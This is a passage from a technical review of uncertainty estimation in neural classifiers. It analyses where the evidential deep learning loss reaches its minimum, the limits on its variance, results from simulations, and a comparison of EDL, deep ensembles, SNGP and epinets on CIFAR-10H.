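where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. If the solution would be below 1, the parameter stays at 1. The classes that never occur also stay at 1 in all of these examples. With ten classes, the results are:

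| Label split | Most common class | Second class | Each of the other eight | S | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | tends to 1 | – | tends to 0 | no limit | tends to 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.67 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 27.1 | 0.37 |
| 90/10 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 18.2 | 0.55 |
| 60/40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.084 | 11.9 | 0.84 |
| 50/50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 11.7 | 0.85 |

(In the first row, the second class is one of the nine that never occur.)

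When annotators split 50/50 between cat and dog, the network should give each class a probability of 0.5. At the minimum of the evidential loss, it instead gives each 0.16 and spreads the remaining 0.68 over the eight classes that no annotator chose. With a 95/5 split, the class with 5% of the labels gets almost the same probability as the classes with none.

The total evidence in the 50/50 case is only 1.73, compared with the statistician's 100 after 100 labels. More labels would not raise it, because the loss includes the penalty once for every label. The fit term and the penalty both grow in proportion to the number of labels, so the minimum does not move.

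The number of classes matters because each class starts with a parameter of 1, which only evidence for other classes can outweigh. With ten classes and a 50/50 split, the eight absent classes account for 8 of the 11.7 units in S. With two classes, none are absent and the distortion is mild. A 90/10 split then gives the common class a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.50 when there are ten classes, and a 50/50 split gives each class exactly 0.5. Tests on two-class problems can therefore miss most of the effect.

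The recommended squared-error form is worse. For the 50/50 split among ten classes, it gives the two real classes a probability of 0.110 each and the others 0.098 each, which is almost uniform. For the 95/5 split, it gives the common class about 0.56 instead of 0.67. Squared error has an upper limit, so a better fit can never reduce the loss by much, while the penalty is the same as before. The ordinary log-loss of the mean falls between the other two forms, giving each real class 0.142 and each of the others 0.090 for the 50/50 split.

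A smaller penalty reduces the distortion. With λ = 0.1 and the log form, cat and dog get 0.33 each in the 50/50 case. But the data don't determine the right weight.

In the log-form examples, the most common label always has the highest probability, so at the minimum of the loss, disagreement damages calibration much more than accuracy. This fits the results of Johnson and colleagues, who measured an ECE-1 of 1.04 for EDL on CIFAR-10H, against 0.02 or 0.03 for the ensemble, SNGP and the epinet. If the labels for every test image were split 50/50 and the network were exactly at the log-form minimum, ECE-1 would be 1.36.

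The calculation assumes that the network cannot distinguish the images that annotators labelled cat from those they labelled dog. A large network trained on one label per image can instead memorise the labels. No image has conflicting labels in that case, so the loss pushes the network towards certainty on all of them. Real training can end anywhere between these extremes.

Training may also stop short of the minimum. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that the fit term has zero gradient on any example for which the network outputs zero evidence for every class, so the network learns nothing from that example's label. With ReLU, this happens whenever all the outputs before the activation are negative. The penalty cannot correct this, and on other examples it pushes the network towards zero evidence. They report that a ReLU network trained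 with the squared-error form reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, almost 40 percentage points below a softmax network.

Label disagreement makes the problem more likely. When an image's labels are split 50/50 between two classes, the loss is lowest with evidence of only 0.87 for each of them, which is close to the region where learning stops. This could lower accuracy as well as calibration, although Pandey and Yu did not study disagreement.

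### Without the penalty

Removing the penalty fixes the mean but makes the variance useless. For a 50/50 split, suppose cat and dog both have parameter a and the other classes stay at 1. The average log-form loss is then ψ(2a + 8) − ψ(a). It is 1.06 at a = 10, where cat and dog each have a mean probability of 0.36, and 0.73 at a = 100, where each has 0.48. The loss approaches its lower bound, log 2 ≈ 0.69, only as a goes to infinity, which drives the variance to zero even though the labels disagree.

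The mean therefore tends to the correct 0.5, and the variance tends to zero. The squared-error form behaves the same way, because more evidence shrinks its variance term. In practice the evidence stops growing when training stops, so its size depends on the learning rate and training length as well as the data.

The ordinary log-loss of the mean depends on S only through the predicted probabilities. In a two-class problem, parameters of 10 and 30 therefore give the same loss as 100 and 300 on any data, although the variance differs by a factor of about ten.

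### The variance ceiling

EDL's variance also has an upper limit. The product pₖ(1 − pₖ) is at most 0.25, and S is at least K because each parameter is at least 1. The variance of a class probability therefore cannot exceed

0.25 / (K + 1),

which is about 0.023 for ten classes and 0.00025 for 1,000.

Even this bound is loose. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.5 requires S to be at least 18, so the product cannot be at its largest when S is at its smallest. The variance of a single class is at most about 0.015. The total over all ten classes is at most 0.082, which occurs when there is no evidence.

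The squared error can be far larger than the reported variance. Suppose the network has no evidence and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, which Sensoy and colleagues describe as the "I do not know" state. If all annotators agree on the label, the squared error summed over classes is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, about 11 times the reported variance. If they split 50/50 between two classes, the error is 0.40, about five times the variance.

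At the log-form minimum for a 50/50 split, the prediction is badly wrong, with a squared error of 0.29, but the total variance is only 0.07, about a quarter of that error. A test set made up of such images would have an ECE-2 of 0.22.

The ceiling comes from adding 1 to the evidence, which prevents standard EDL from producing Dirichlet parameters below 1. With parameters below 1, the variance for a class with a mean of 0.5 can come close to 0.25. Such a distribution would describe the biased coins well, since it puts most of its weight near the extremes.

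The other measure, u, has no such ceiling. It is 0.85 for the 50/50 split and 0.37 for the 95/5 split, however many labels the network has seen. If u measured lack of knowledge, it would fall towards zero as labels accumulated. Here it mostly measures disagreement between labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Because u is high where the prediction is poor, it could help a user decide which predictions to reject, although the loss caused the error that a high u indicates.

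### The results of Bengs and colleagues

The minimum above belongs to one particular loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether losses of this general kind could ever give a sensible measure of epistemic uncertainty. They studied repeated labels of a single input, like tosses of one coin, and let the model output any distribution over the coin's probability of heads, Dirichlet or not. They required two things of the distribution that minimises the loss:

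- Its uncertainty must not increase, on average, as the number of tosses grows, and must decrease at some point.
- With endless tosses, it must concentrate entirely on the true probability.

Their first theorem covers losses that have no penalty and average an ordinary loss over the output distribution. If the ordinary loss is convex, as log-loss and squared error are, concentrating the distribution at its mean never increases the loss, for the same reason that averaging helps an ensemble. The model therefore minimises its loss by reporting no uncertainty even after one toss, which violates the first requirement.

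Two further theorems apply when the loss includes a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution. If the penalty's weight λ is too large, the minimum never concentrates on the true probability. If λ is too small, the minimum is a single point at every sample size, according to the corresponding theorem. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a gap between these two ranges of λ, but they expect tighter proofs to narrow it.

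For the log-loss, an exact solution settles what happens in the gap. The minimum is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

αₖ = 1 + (frequency of label k) / λ,

so S = K + 1/λ for any number of labels. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove a general version of this result for a wide class of evidential losses. With λ = 1, one toss of a fair coin gives parameters of 2 and 1 and a variance of 0.056. Endless tosses give 1.5 and 1.5 and a variance of 0.063, so the uncertainty rises slightly with more data.

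This solution supports the conclusion of Bengs and colleagues, with one correction. For any positive λ, the distribution does not concentrate on the truth, so their second requirement always fails. But it does not become a single point either, so the theorem about small weights describes only the limit as λ approaches zero.

Their simulation supports the argument less well than the theorems do. They computed the minimum for a range of sample sizes N and weights λ, using the squared error, and measured the entropy of the result on a grid where the uniform distribution has an entropy of 9.97. For a fair coin, the entropy was 4.87 with N = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, 4.94 with N = 10,000 and λ = 1, and 4.87 with N = 100,000 and λ = 10. N/λ is 10,000 in all three cases.

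That pattern arises when the loss applies the penalty once to the whole dataset, as Bayesian inference does with a prior. Uncertainty then falls as data accumulate, as it did in the simulation. EDL applies the penalty once per example, so a larger dataset does not reduce uncertainty in this way.

Another difference is that Bengs and colleagues penalise evidence for every class, while Sensoy and colleagues exempt the labelled class, so the theorems about λ do not apply directly to standard EDL. The minimum of the standard EDL loss still fails both requirements. After a single label, the loss is lowest with unlimited evidence for that label, which means complete certainty. After infinitely many labels split 50/50 between two of ten classes, S is 11.7 at the minimum, so the distribution is still wide.

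### Could another loss work?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for any loss that would do better. They started from proper scoring rules, which are losses such as the log-loss that reward a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities. They asked whether a loss could do the same when the forecaster reports a distribution over probabilities and the outcome is a single label.

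By their theorem for classification, no loss can do this if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is almost continuous and ranks reports purely by the average probability they give to the observed label. The second is that the loss sometimes scores a report as better despite a lower average probability for the observed label, which can happen when a penalty favours flat distributions, and that the differences in loss between labels satisfy an inequality. Bengs and colleagues consider this inequality a mild restriction when no class is worse to get wrong than another. They note that the two conditions do not cover every loss.

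The first case is stated too broadly. In a two-class problem, the squared error of the average prediction meets the condition, and an honest report minimises its expected value, but so does any other report with the same average.

The fair coin and the biased coins show why no loss of this kind can do more. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that it is equally likely to be biased 90% or 10% towards heads. Both give a single toss a 50% chance of landing heads, so under any such loss, a given report has the same expected loss for both. Their honest reports differ, so they cannot both be the unique minimum of that expected loss. This argument assumes nothing about continuity or penalties.

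This argument assumes that the loss scores one label at a time. The two forecasters disagree about pairs of tosses, so a loss that scores two labels of the same input together can distinguish them. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, because nobody can observe samples of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by training on pairs of labels. They also aim for second-order calibration rather than a faithful report of a forecaster's private belief.

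### Replies from users of EDL

Recent work that uses EDL mostly accepts these criticisms but defends the method on practical grounds. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies EDL to users' clicks, accepts that the loss does not produce a properly shaped distribution but treats EDL as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. It uses an entropy term to spread the distribution over several hypotheses and stops training before the distribution collapses to a point.

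Theorems about exact minima don't directly apply to a network that stops training early, since it never reaches one. But the amount of uncertainty then depends on when training stops and how strong the entropy term is. The resulting variance may still rank inputs from more to less uncertain, but a good ECE-2 depends on its absolute value. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes EDL's epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute.

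*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) instead treats EDL as ordinary classification with an unusual loss. The loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution has a closed formula, so the network is minimising a function of its outputs. The paper proves that for smooth losses this function differs from the loss of the mean prediction by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1). A standard softmax classifier fits the same framework if one takes the exponentials of its class scores as the Dirichlet parameters, without adding 1.

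In experiments on recognising spoken commands, the simplified losses matched standard EDL in accuracy and in how well the uncertainty scores identified predictions to withhold. This supports using EDL to decide when to abstain, but it also suggests that averaging over a distribution contributes little to those decisions, since a loss that scores only the mean does about as well.

The approximation is weakest where annotators disagree, because S is small there. Simplifying the fit term to the ordinary log-loss of the mean does not remove the distortion. With the full penalty and labels split 50/50 between two of ten classes, the predicted probability of each of those two classes is still only 0.142.

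## Simulations in which the true probabilities are known

The calculations above describe exact minima, which a trained network may never reach, so a simulation is used to test what networks do in practice. The experimenter chooses the true label probabilities, draws labels from them, trains the models, and compares each reported variance with the actual squared error.

### A probability that oscillates too fast to fit

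Johnson and colleagues built a task with a single input number, x, and two classes. They drew 25,000 values of x from a standard normal distribution, with two labels for each. The true probability of class 1 is (1 + 0.98u) / 2, where

u = 0.6 cos(v) + 0.4 cos(4.2x).

The quantity v rises steeply with x near zero and slowly farther away. The waves it produces are about 0.05 wide near x = 0 and 0.7 wide near x = 2. Near x = 0, the probability of class 1 swings between about 0.40 and 0.99.

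A model that misses these waves is underfitting, because there is enough data to reveal them. Each wave near zero contains about 500 inputs and 1,000 labels, so a histogram with ten bars per wave would estimate each bar's height with a standard error of about 0.05.

Such a model would predict about 0.70 everywhere near zero. That prediction is calibrated, because about 70% of the labels there are class 1, but it typically differs from the true probability by 0.21. The correct variance is therefore about 0.043.

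Johnson and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight small networks, a Gaussian process classifier and an EDL network. They did not include SNGP or an epinet, though the Gaussian process is related to SNGP but works on x itself instead of learned features. All the methods were close to calibrated in the ordinary sense. However, the ensemble and the Gaussian process gave low uncertainty estimates near x = 0, where they missed the waves, while EDL gave high ones near x = 2, where it fitted well. The ensemble and the Gaussian process were overconfident in the same way when Johnson and colleagues replaced the waves with a random piecewise linear curve.

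The ensemble failed because its members missed the same structure, so their predictions differed little. The Gaussian process failed because of its prior. Its length scale, which sets how quickly the curve can change, was 0.15, about three times the width of a wave. Under that prior, the difference in log-odds between a peak and the next trough has a standard deviation of about 0.35, but the true difference is about 5. The reported variance reflects only the uncertainty among curves that are plausible under the prior, and 50,000 labels leave little of that uncertainty.

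Johnson and colleagues chose this length scale to emphasise the problem. The marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for comparing priors, was higher for a length scale of 0.05, which fitted better but still imperfectly. A careful user could therefore have reduced the error, although the variance would not have shown where the fit was poor.

EDL's high uncertainty follows from its loss. With two classes and labels split 50/50, the log form of the loss with λ = 1 is minimized at S ≈ 2.7, which gives each class probability a variance of 0.068 however many labels there are. The variance with no evidence is 0.083, so EDL's uncertainty stays close to its no-evidence level even when its prediction of 50% is exactly right.

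Changing the penalty weight greatly altered the size of the variance, but Johnson and colleagues found no weight at which EDL could identify underfitting. As with the fair and biased coins, a loss that scores one label at a time does not distinguish a wavy stretch where the probability of class 1 averages 70% from a flat stretch at 70%. Pairs of labels do distinguish them, because two labels for the same input are both class 1 about 53% of the time in the wavy stretch and 49% in the flat one. When Johnson and colleagues trained a similar network to predict pairs, its variance matched the squared error even where it underfitted, but the network was still overconfident beyond the range of the data.

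### Retraining on fresh samples

Jürgens and colleagues compared EDL with a different standard. If a network's uncertainty comes from limited data, retraining it on a new training set of the same size should change its prediction. They call the spread of predictions over such training sets the reference distribution, and argue that an evidential network should output something close to it.

In the classification experiment, the probability of class 1 is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, where it ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. The curve is simple, but the labels are noisy. With 100 examples, a tenth of the input range contains about ten labels, and the share of class 1 among them has a standard error of roughly 0.14.

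Jürgens and colleagues estimated the reference distribution by training an ordinary network with two hidden layers on each of 100 freshly drawn training sets. They then trained evidential networks of the same design, with an extra output, on single training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. They tried the ordinary log-loss of the mean prediction and the log-loss averaged over the output distribution, with and without a penalty that favours flat distributions.

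The log-loss of the mean has the identifiability problem noted earlier, because it does not determine the overall size of the Dirichlet parameters. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starts, and the sizes of the parameters varied widely, so the reported uncertainty depended largely on the random start.

The averaged loss had a convergence problem instead. Without a penalty, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the training data, and the output distribution had nearly collapsed to a point. A penalty reduced both problems, but the output distribution stayed relatively far from the reference distribution at every penalty weight tested, up to 0.5, both inside and outside the range of the training data.

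They also prove that minimising a loss with such a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone under a limit on the total penalty over the training set. The weight λ sets this limit. The penalty falls as the distributions become flatter, so the limit caps certainty, although they call it an uncertainty budget that the network cannot exceed. The user's choice of λ therefore determines the overall level of uncertainty.

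This is why Jürgens and colleagues call EDL's epistemic uncertainty relative rather than absolute. Suppose a network gives variances of 0.01 and 0.02 for two inputs, and a different λ would have given 0.03 and 0.06. The second input has the higher variance in both cases, which may be enough to decide which images to send to a human. But neither pair of variances measures how far the prediction would move if one retrained the network.

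### What retraining misses

The reference distribution does not capture the full error either. If every retrained network smoothed over the waves in Johnson and colleagues' task, the distribution would be narrow, but the predictions would still be wrong.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured both the spread and the systematic error in a simulated regression problem whose curve changes quickly on one side and slowly on the other. They built their reference distribution from 20 training sets with ten random starts each, so it included the effects of both. With 500 training examples, the reference distribution's average variance was 0.013, while a deep ensemble's estimate was 0.004 and a Gaussian process's was 0.008.

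They attribute the ensemble's shortfall to its members sharing one training set, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In their breakdown, the random starts contributed more variance than the training sets at almost every point, so an ensemble that fully captured the variance from the starts should have produced at least about half of the reference variance.

The systematic error was larger than the reported uncertainty. The ensemble's predictions deviated from the true curve by 0.10 on average, while its variance of 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.06. For the Gaussian process, the figures were 0.17 and 0.09. The networks' estimates of noise in the data also included part of this error. The same would happen in the classification task of Johnson and colleagues if every ensemble member predicted 0.70 near zero. The ensemble's estimate of label randomness would then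 include the whole uncertainty of 0.21, although 0.043 of it comes from the missed waves.

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that current methods are fundamentally incomplete because a model has no access to the true distribution and so cannot account for its own bias. This holds for methods trained on one label per input, but the results from the pair-trained network show that two labels per input carry information about that bias.

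Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, responds that an uncertainty estimate can still be trustworthy in a narrower sense, which he calls epistemic calibration. It requires that, among all inputs for which a model outputs the same distribution over probabilities, the share in class 1 equals the mean of that distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because a model fails it if its 70% predictions are right on average but too high when the ensemble members agree and too low when they disagree.

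An ensemble that smooths over the waves could still pass this test, because it predicts 70% with almost no variance and 70% of the labels are class 1. Hoarau acknowledges that his definition averages over inputs with the same output, whereas Jiménez and colleagues compare each prediction with the true probability for that input. Epistemic calibration therefore does not address their objection about bias.

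### Far from the training data

Underfitting occurs where there are plenty of data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, also examined what happens where there are none. They compared six classifiers:

- an ensemble of 20 networks
- a variant of that ensemble that biases its members towards different classes
- EDL
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network at each prediction
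- a Gaussian process
- a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the distribution of the inputs as well as the labels

The inputs are points in a plane. The class determines how far from the centre a point tends to lie, and the direction is random. The average distances for the two classes are 10 and 18 in one dataset and 6 and 12 in the other. The classes overlap so much that even someone who knew the true probabilities could classify only about 74% of points correctly.

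All six methods were reasonably well calibrated in the region where most of the training data lay, and generally improved as the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points. They differed at distances of 80 to 1,000, where the networks usually gave one class a probability close to 1, with uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process's probabilities moved towards 0.5, and it reported high uncertainty. The mixture model also reported high uncertainty, but its probabilities drifted towards 1 with more training data, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect is a numerical error.

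The networks behave this way because a network with ReLU activations is a linear function of its input far from the data. The gap between the class scores therefore usually keeps growing with distance, and softmax converts a large gap into a probability close to 1 for one class. If the probabilities from every member of an ensemble approach 1 for the same class, the disagreement between members vanishes.

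In these datasets, certainty at large distances can be correct because the more spread-out class dominates there. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore also made a dataset in which the two classes have identical distributions, so the true probability is 50% everywhere. Far from the data, the ensemble's predictions varied greatly with the training settings and the direction. When its penalty was small enough, EDL predicted 50% with an uncertainty near zero. This prediction happened to be correct, but EDL had no nearby data to justify such confidence.

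Replacing ReLU with tanh, an activation function with bounded output, sometimes made the uncertainty of EDL and the ensembles rise away from the data, but not consistently across datasets or training set sizes. Grefsrud and colleagues did not test an epinet or SNGP, although SNGP is designed mainly to make uncertainty grow away from the data.

They also found that EDL's average uncertainty on ordinary test points rose with the size of the training set, while the other methods' uncertainty fell or stayed constant. A possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the EDL loss is minimized by unlimited evidence when an input has a single label, but by limited evidence when it has many conflicting labels.

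However, their EDL results are weak evidence about the standard version of the method. Sensoy and colleagues recommended a penalty weight of 1, but here it never exceeded about 0.02, which is so weak that it barely distorts the predicted probabilities.

### Why two-class tests hide the EDL error

With two classes, even the full penalty distorts the predictions only mildly, because there are no unused classes to receive probability. The table compares the resulting error with the reported variance at the minimum of the log-form loss with λ = 1. The last two columns are sums over classes.

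| Classes | Label split | Predicted probabilities of the two observed classes | Squared error | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50/50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 90/10 | 0.84 and 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 50/50 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 90/10 | 0.50 and 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In a simulation with two classes, EDL appears well calibrated but overly uncertain, because its predictions are nearly right and its reported variance is far too large. With ten classes, the predictions are badly wrong and the variance is too small.

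EDL's calibration on CIFAR-10H had been unexpectedly poor, so Johnson and colleagues minimised the EDL loss directly for invented label distributions, without a network or images. This confirmed the error with many classes. When the labels disagreed, the resulting prediction gave too much probability to classes that never occurred, and the estimate of its distance from the true distribution was too low.

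### From small simulations to large networks

These simulations disprove the general claim that a low variance implies a small error, since they include several counterexamples in which the size and location of the error are known exactly. They don't show how often large networks make such errors, because the networks were small, the inputs had one or two dimensions, and Johnson and colleagues designed their curve to be hard to fit.

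The failure of uncertainty estimates in such a simple setting does not imply that they will fail on modern high-dimensional data, although Jiménez and colleagues argue that it leaves little hope there. The failure depends on how badly a network underfits, and a large image model may fit photographs better than a small network fits a rapid wave. It may also underfit in ways that don't resemble underfitting on a one-dimensional curve. Grefsrud and colleagues are more careful and warn against generalising beyond their datasets and methods.

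Retraining is hard to apply to large models because it takes so much compute. For a real dataset of 1.2 million taxi trips, Jiménez and colleagues approximated fresh samples by dividing the data into 100 separate parts and training five small networks on each. Each of the 500 networks was trained on only 1% of the data, so the result applies to networks trained on about 12,000 trips.

Measuring the gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones is easier, since with two independent labels per test input it requires neither retraining nor known probabilities. For two-class problems, Ciosek and colleagues prove that one can estimate the second-order calibration error of any model from such labels if one adds a little random noise to the model's outputs. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of test inputs, and the bound on it does not depend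 on the size of the network.

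## The four methods on images labelled by many people

The simulations prove that these methods' estimates of their own errors can be wrong, but not how wrong they are on photographs. Johnson and colleagues compared EDL, a deep ensemble, SNGP and an epinet under the same conditions on CIFAR-10H, whose images have about 50 labels each. No other published comparison appears to include all four.

### The design

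All the methods used the same base network, a Wide ResNet 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width. Because CIFAR-10H is small, the networks were trained first on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10N, which have three labels each, and then on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10H. The other 5,000 formed the test set. At each training step, Johnson and colleagues drew two of an image's labels at random, and the four methods treated them as separate examples.

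For each method, they tried 250 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in the first stage and another 500 in the second. They kept the combination with the lowest KL divergence from the annotators' distribution on 2,000 held-out images, which they later added back to the training set. They did not select on ECE-2 because computing it requires more than the usual single label per image. The ensemble reused the settings of a single network.

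This mimics ordinary practice, but the KL divergence depends only on the mean prediction, so the search could not correct a variance that was too large or too small. The constants that set the scale of the variance, such as the scale of the epinet's prior part, kept their published values.

EDL's penalty weight followed the recommended schedule, ending at 1, and was not part of the search either. The EDL network used the log form of the loss and replaced ReLU with softplus, whose output is always above zero, so the evidence for a class could never be zero.

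### Good predictions, too little variance

The table gives averages over eight training runs. ECE-2, the reported variance, the squared error and ECE-1 are sums over the ten classes. Accuracy is measured against the original CIFAR-10 labels. The plain network does not output a variance, so Johnson and colleagues assigned it p(1 − p), which would be right on average if each image's label were certain.

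| Method | ECE-2 | Reported variance | Squared error | ECE-1 | Accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.02 | 93.9% | 0.18 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.03 | 94.9% | 0.15 |
| SNGP covariance head | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.02 | 94.9% | 0.15 |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.02 | 93.4% | 0.19 |
| EDL | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 1.04 | 88.5% | 1.09 |

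The ensemble and SNGP predict equally well, and both are about one percentage point more accurate than the plain network. SNGP uses one network, while the ensemble uses eight. The epinet is half a point less accurate than the plain network. This gap is about five times its standard error over the eight runs, so random starts do not explain it, but training the epinet jointly with the base network might.

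The ensemble, the epinet and SNGP are all well calibrated in the ordinary sense, but their variances are far too small. The variance is about a quarter of the actual squared error for the ensemble, a fifth for the epinet and a tenth for SNGP.

The ensemble, the epinet and SNGP understate their errors at almost every level of certainty, not just on a few difficult images. ECE-2 is always at least as large as the gap between the average variance and the average squared error, and it equals that gap only if the variance is too low in every bin or too high in every bin. For the ensemble, the gap is 0.053 − 0.014 = 0.039, which is exactly its ECE-2. The epinet's gap also matches its ECE-2 exactly, and SNGP's matches to within rounding.

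A model that always reported a variance of zero would have an ECE-2 equal to its squared error. For SNGP's predictions, that is 0.052, so the covariance head's 0.048 is hardly better than reporting no uncertainty at all. The ensemble does somewhat better, with an ECE-2 of 0.039 against a zero-variance baseline of 0.053.

However, ECE-2 tests only whether the variance has the right size, not whether it identifies the right images to send to a human. If SNGP reported the same variance of 0.0052 for every class of every image, the total would match its average squared error and its ECE-2 would be close to zero, but the variance would be useless for choosing which images to send.

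### How much of EDL's error comes from the loss

EDL's most likely class is correct for 88.5% of the images, but its probabilities are far off, with an ECE-1 of 1.04 out of a possible 2. The loss contributes to this error by spreading probability over classes that no annotator chose.

Given those predictions, EDL could not have had a low ECE-2. With ten classes, its total variance cannot exceed 0.082. The squared error was 0.430, so ECE-2 had to be at least 0.348, whatever variance the network output. This minimum is more than nine tenths of the measured 0.377.

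Whether the loss explains the full size of the prediction error is less clear. At the minimum of the log-form loss, the probability of the most common class is close to

1 / (1 + Kε),

where K is the number of classes and ε is the share of labels that go to other classes. This approximation follows from the equation for the minimum and closely reproduces the exact values for ten classes, such as 0.67 for a share of 5%.

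In CIFAR-10H, about 5% of the annotators' labels differ from the original label. If annotators split 95/5 on every test image and the network were exactly at the minimum, ECE-1 would be 0.59 and the squared error 0.09. Disagreement varies between real images, but this hardly changes the result. ECE-1 rises more slowly as disagreement grows, so the variation can only lower it, and the average squared error stays below about 0.10. Annotator disagreement on the test images therefore accounts for at most 57% of the measured ECE-1 and less than a quarter of the squared error.

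A share of 18% fits much better. At that minimum, the top class gets a probability of 0.36, and the reported variance is 0.054, almost the same as the measured 0.053. Such a network would have an ECE-1 of about 1.2 and a squared error of about 0.39 when scored against annotators who agree 95% of the time. The measured values are 1.04 and 0.43.

There are two plausible reasons why the network would behave as if 18% of labels disagreed. First, the low confidence learned in the first training stage may have survived the second, since 18% is the error rate of single labels in CIFAR-10N. Second, the network may confuse some images. If it treats a group of pictures alike and 88.5% of them show cats, the group contains contrary labels even where annotators agree about each picture. Adding the 5% disagreement between annotators brings the share of contrary labels to about 16%. Either explanation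 would be enough, and the experiment does not separate them. In both cases, the loss function makes confidence fall very sharply in response to a modest amount of label mixing.

### Added randomness and scrambled pixels

Noisier labels or a network that fits the images badly can raise the squared error. Johnson and colleagues altered the data in two ways to see how each method responds.

The "extra classes" variant divides every class into three. A dog label, for example, becomes dog-1, dog-2 or dog-3 at random, in fixed proportions. The image doesn't indicate which, so the split adds aleatoric uncertainty, but the fixed proportions make it easy to learn.

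The "scrambled" variant rearranges the central 24 × 24 pixels of every image by the same permutation. A convolutional network underfits these images because it relies on neighbouring pixels belonging together. The rearrangement is reversible, so the true label probabilities stay the same and all the added uncertainty is epistemic.

Each cell below gives ECE-2, followed in brackets by the reported variance and the squared error.

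| Method | Original | Extra classes | Scrambled | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.076 (0.142 / 0.065) | 0.540 (0.574 / 0.034) | 0.051 (0.354 / 0.314) | 0.521 (0.682 / 0.161) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.039 (0.014 / 0.053) | 0.020 (0.007 / 0.027) | 0.261 (0.028 / 0.289) | 0.134 (0.014 / 0.148) |
| SNGP covariance head | 0.048 (0.005 / 0.052) | 0.017 (0.030 / 0.026) | 0.271 (0.014 / 0.285) | 0.112 (0.033 / 0.145) |
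| Epinet | 0.056 (0.015 / 0.071) | 0.054 (0.083 / 0.041) | 0.271 (0.044 / 0.314) | 0.089 (0.087 / 0.163) |
| EDL | 0.377 (0.053 / 0.430) | 0.386 (0.031 / 0.417) | 0.561 (0.068 / 0.629) | 0.387 (0.031 / 0.418) |

The columns for a single change each come from one training run, and the other two each come from eight. Across the eight runs, the standard deviation of ECE-2 was at most 0.003 on the original images and 0.009 with both changes. The jump from 0.020 to 0.261 is therefore far too large to be chance, while the difference between 0.017 and 0.020 means little. Every variant used the settings found for the original images.

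ECE-2 is not comparable between variants with 10 and 30 classes, because splitting a class shrinks squared errors. Suppose a network gives dogs 0.1 too much probability, which is a squared error of 0.01. If dogs are split into three classes and the network has learned their proportions w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total squared error becomes 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²). Johnson and colleagues drew the proportions uniformly at random, so the sum in brackets averages one half. Squared errors should therefore halve on average, although the predictions are just as good.

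The ensemble's figures match this arithmetic almost exactly. Its squared error fell from 0.053 to 0.027, its variance from 0.014 to 0.007 and its ECE-2 from 0.039 to 0.020. Its KL divergence stayed at 0.15, as expected when classes are divided and a network learns the proportions. The ensemble handled the extra label noise well, but its lower ECE-2 does not mean its calibration improved.

SNGP and the epinet reacted differently. Their variances should also have halved, but both rose about sixfold, and the epinet's became twice its squared error. The softmax function is probably a cause, because changes in the scores barely move the top class's probability when it is near 1 but move it a lot when three classes share the probability. Part of the variance meant to measure lack of knowledge in these two methods is therefore a response to randomness in the labels. SNGP's ECE-2 was low on this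 variant, at 0.017, because its variance had been far too small and grew to roughly the right total.

Scrambling had the opposite effect. It made the ensemble's squared error more than five times as large but only doubled its variance. The variances from the three accurate methods were now between 5% and 14% of their squared error, the same kind of failure the ensemble had in the simulation with fast waves. The plain network's crude variance, p(1 − p), was more accurate than any of them because most of the uncertainty on scrambled images is epistemic, although the same formula was the least accurate of all with extra classes.

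The epinet has the best ECE-2 of the four methods when both changes apply, at 0.089, but the other columns suggest that this does not come from an ability to detect underfitting. On scrambled images, adding random sub-classes doubled the epinet's variance from 0.044 to 0.087, while the arithmetic of the division halved its squared error. These two effects, which are unrelated to underfitting, brought the variance and the squared error closer together.

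The same arithmetic weakens an argument about ensembles. Scrambling doubled the ensemble's average variance, and the division halved it back to 0.014, its value on the original images. Johnson and colleagues conclude from the two equal values that the variance does not reveal a task the model fits badly. The variance did rise between the original images and the scrambled ones, although by much less than the error.

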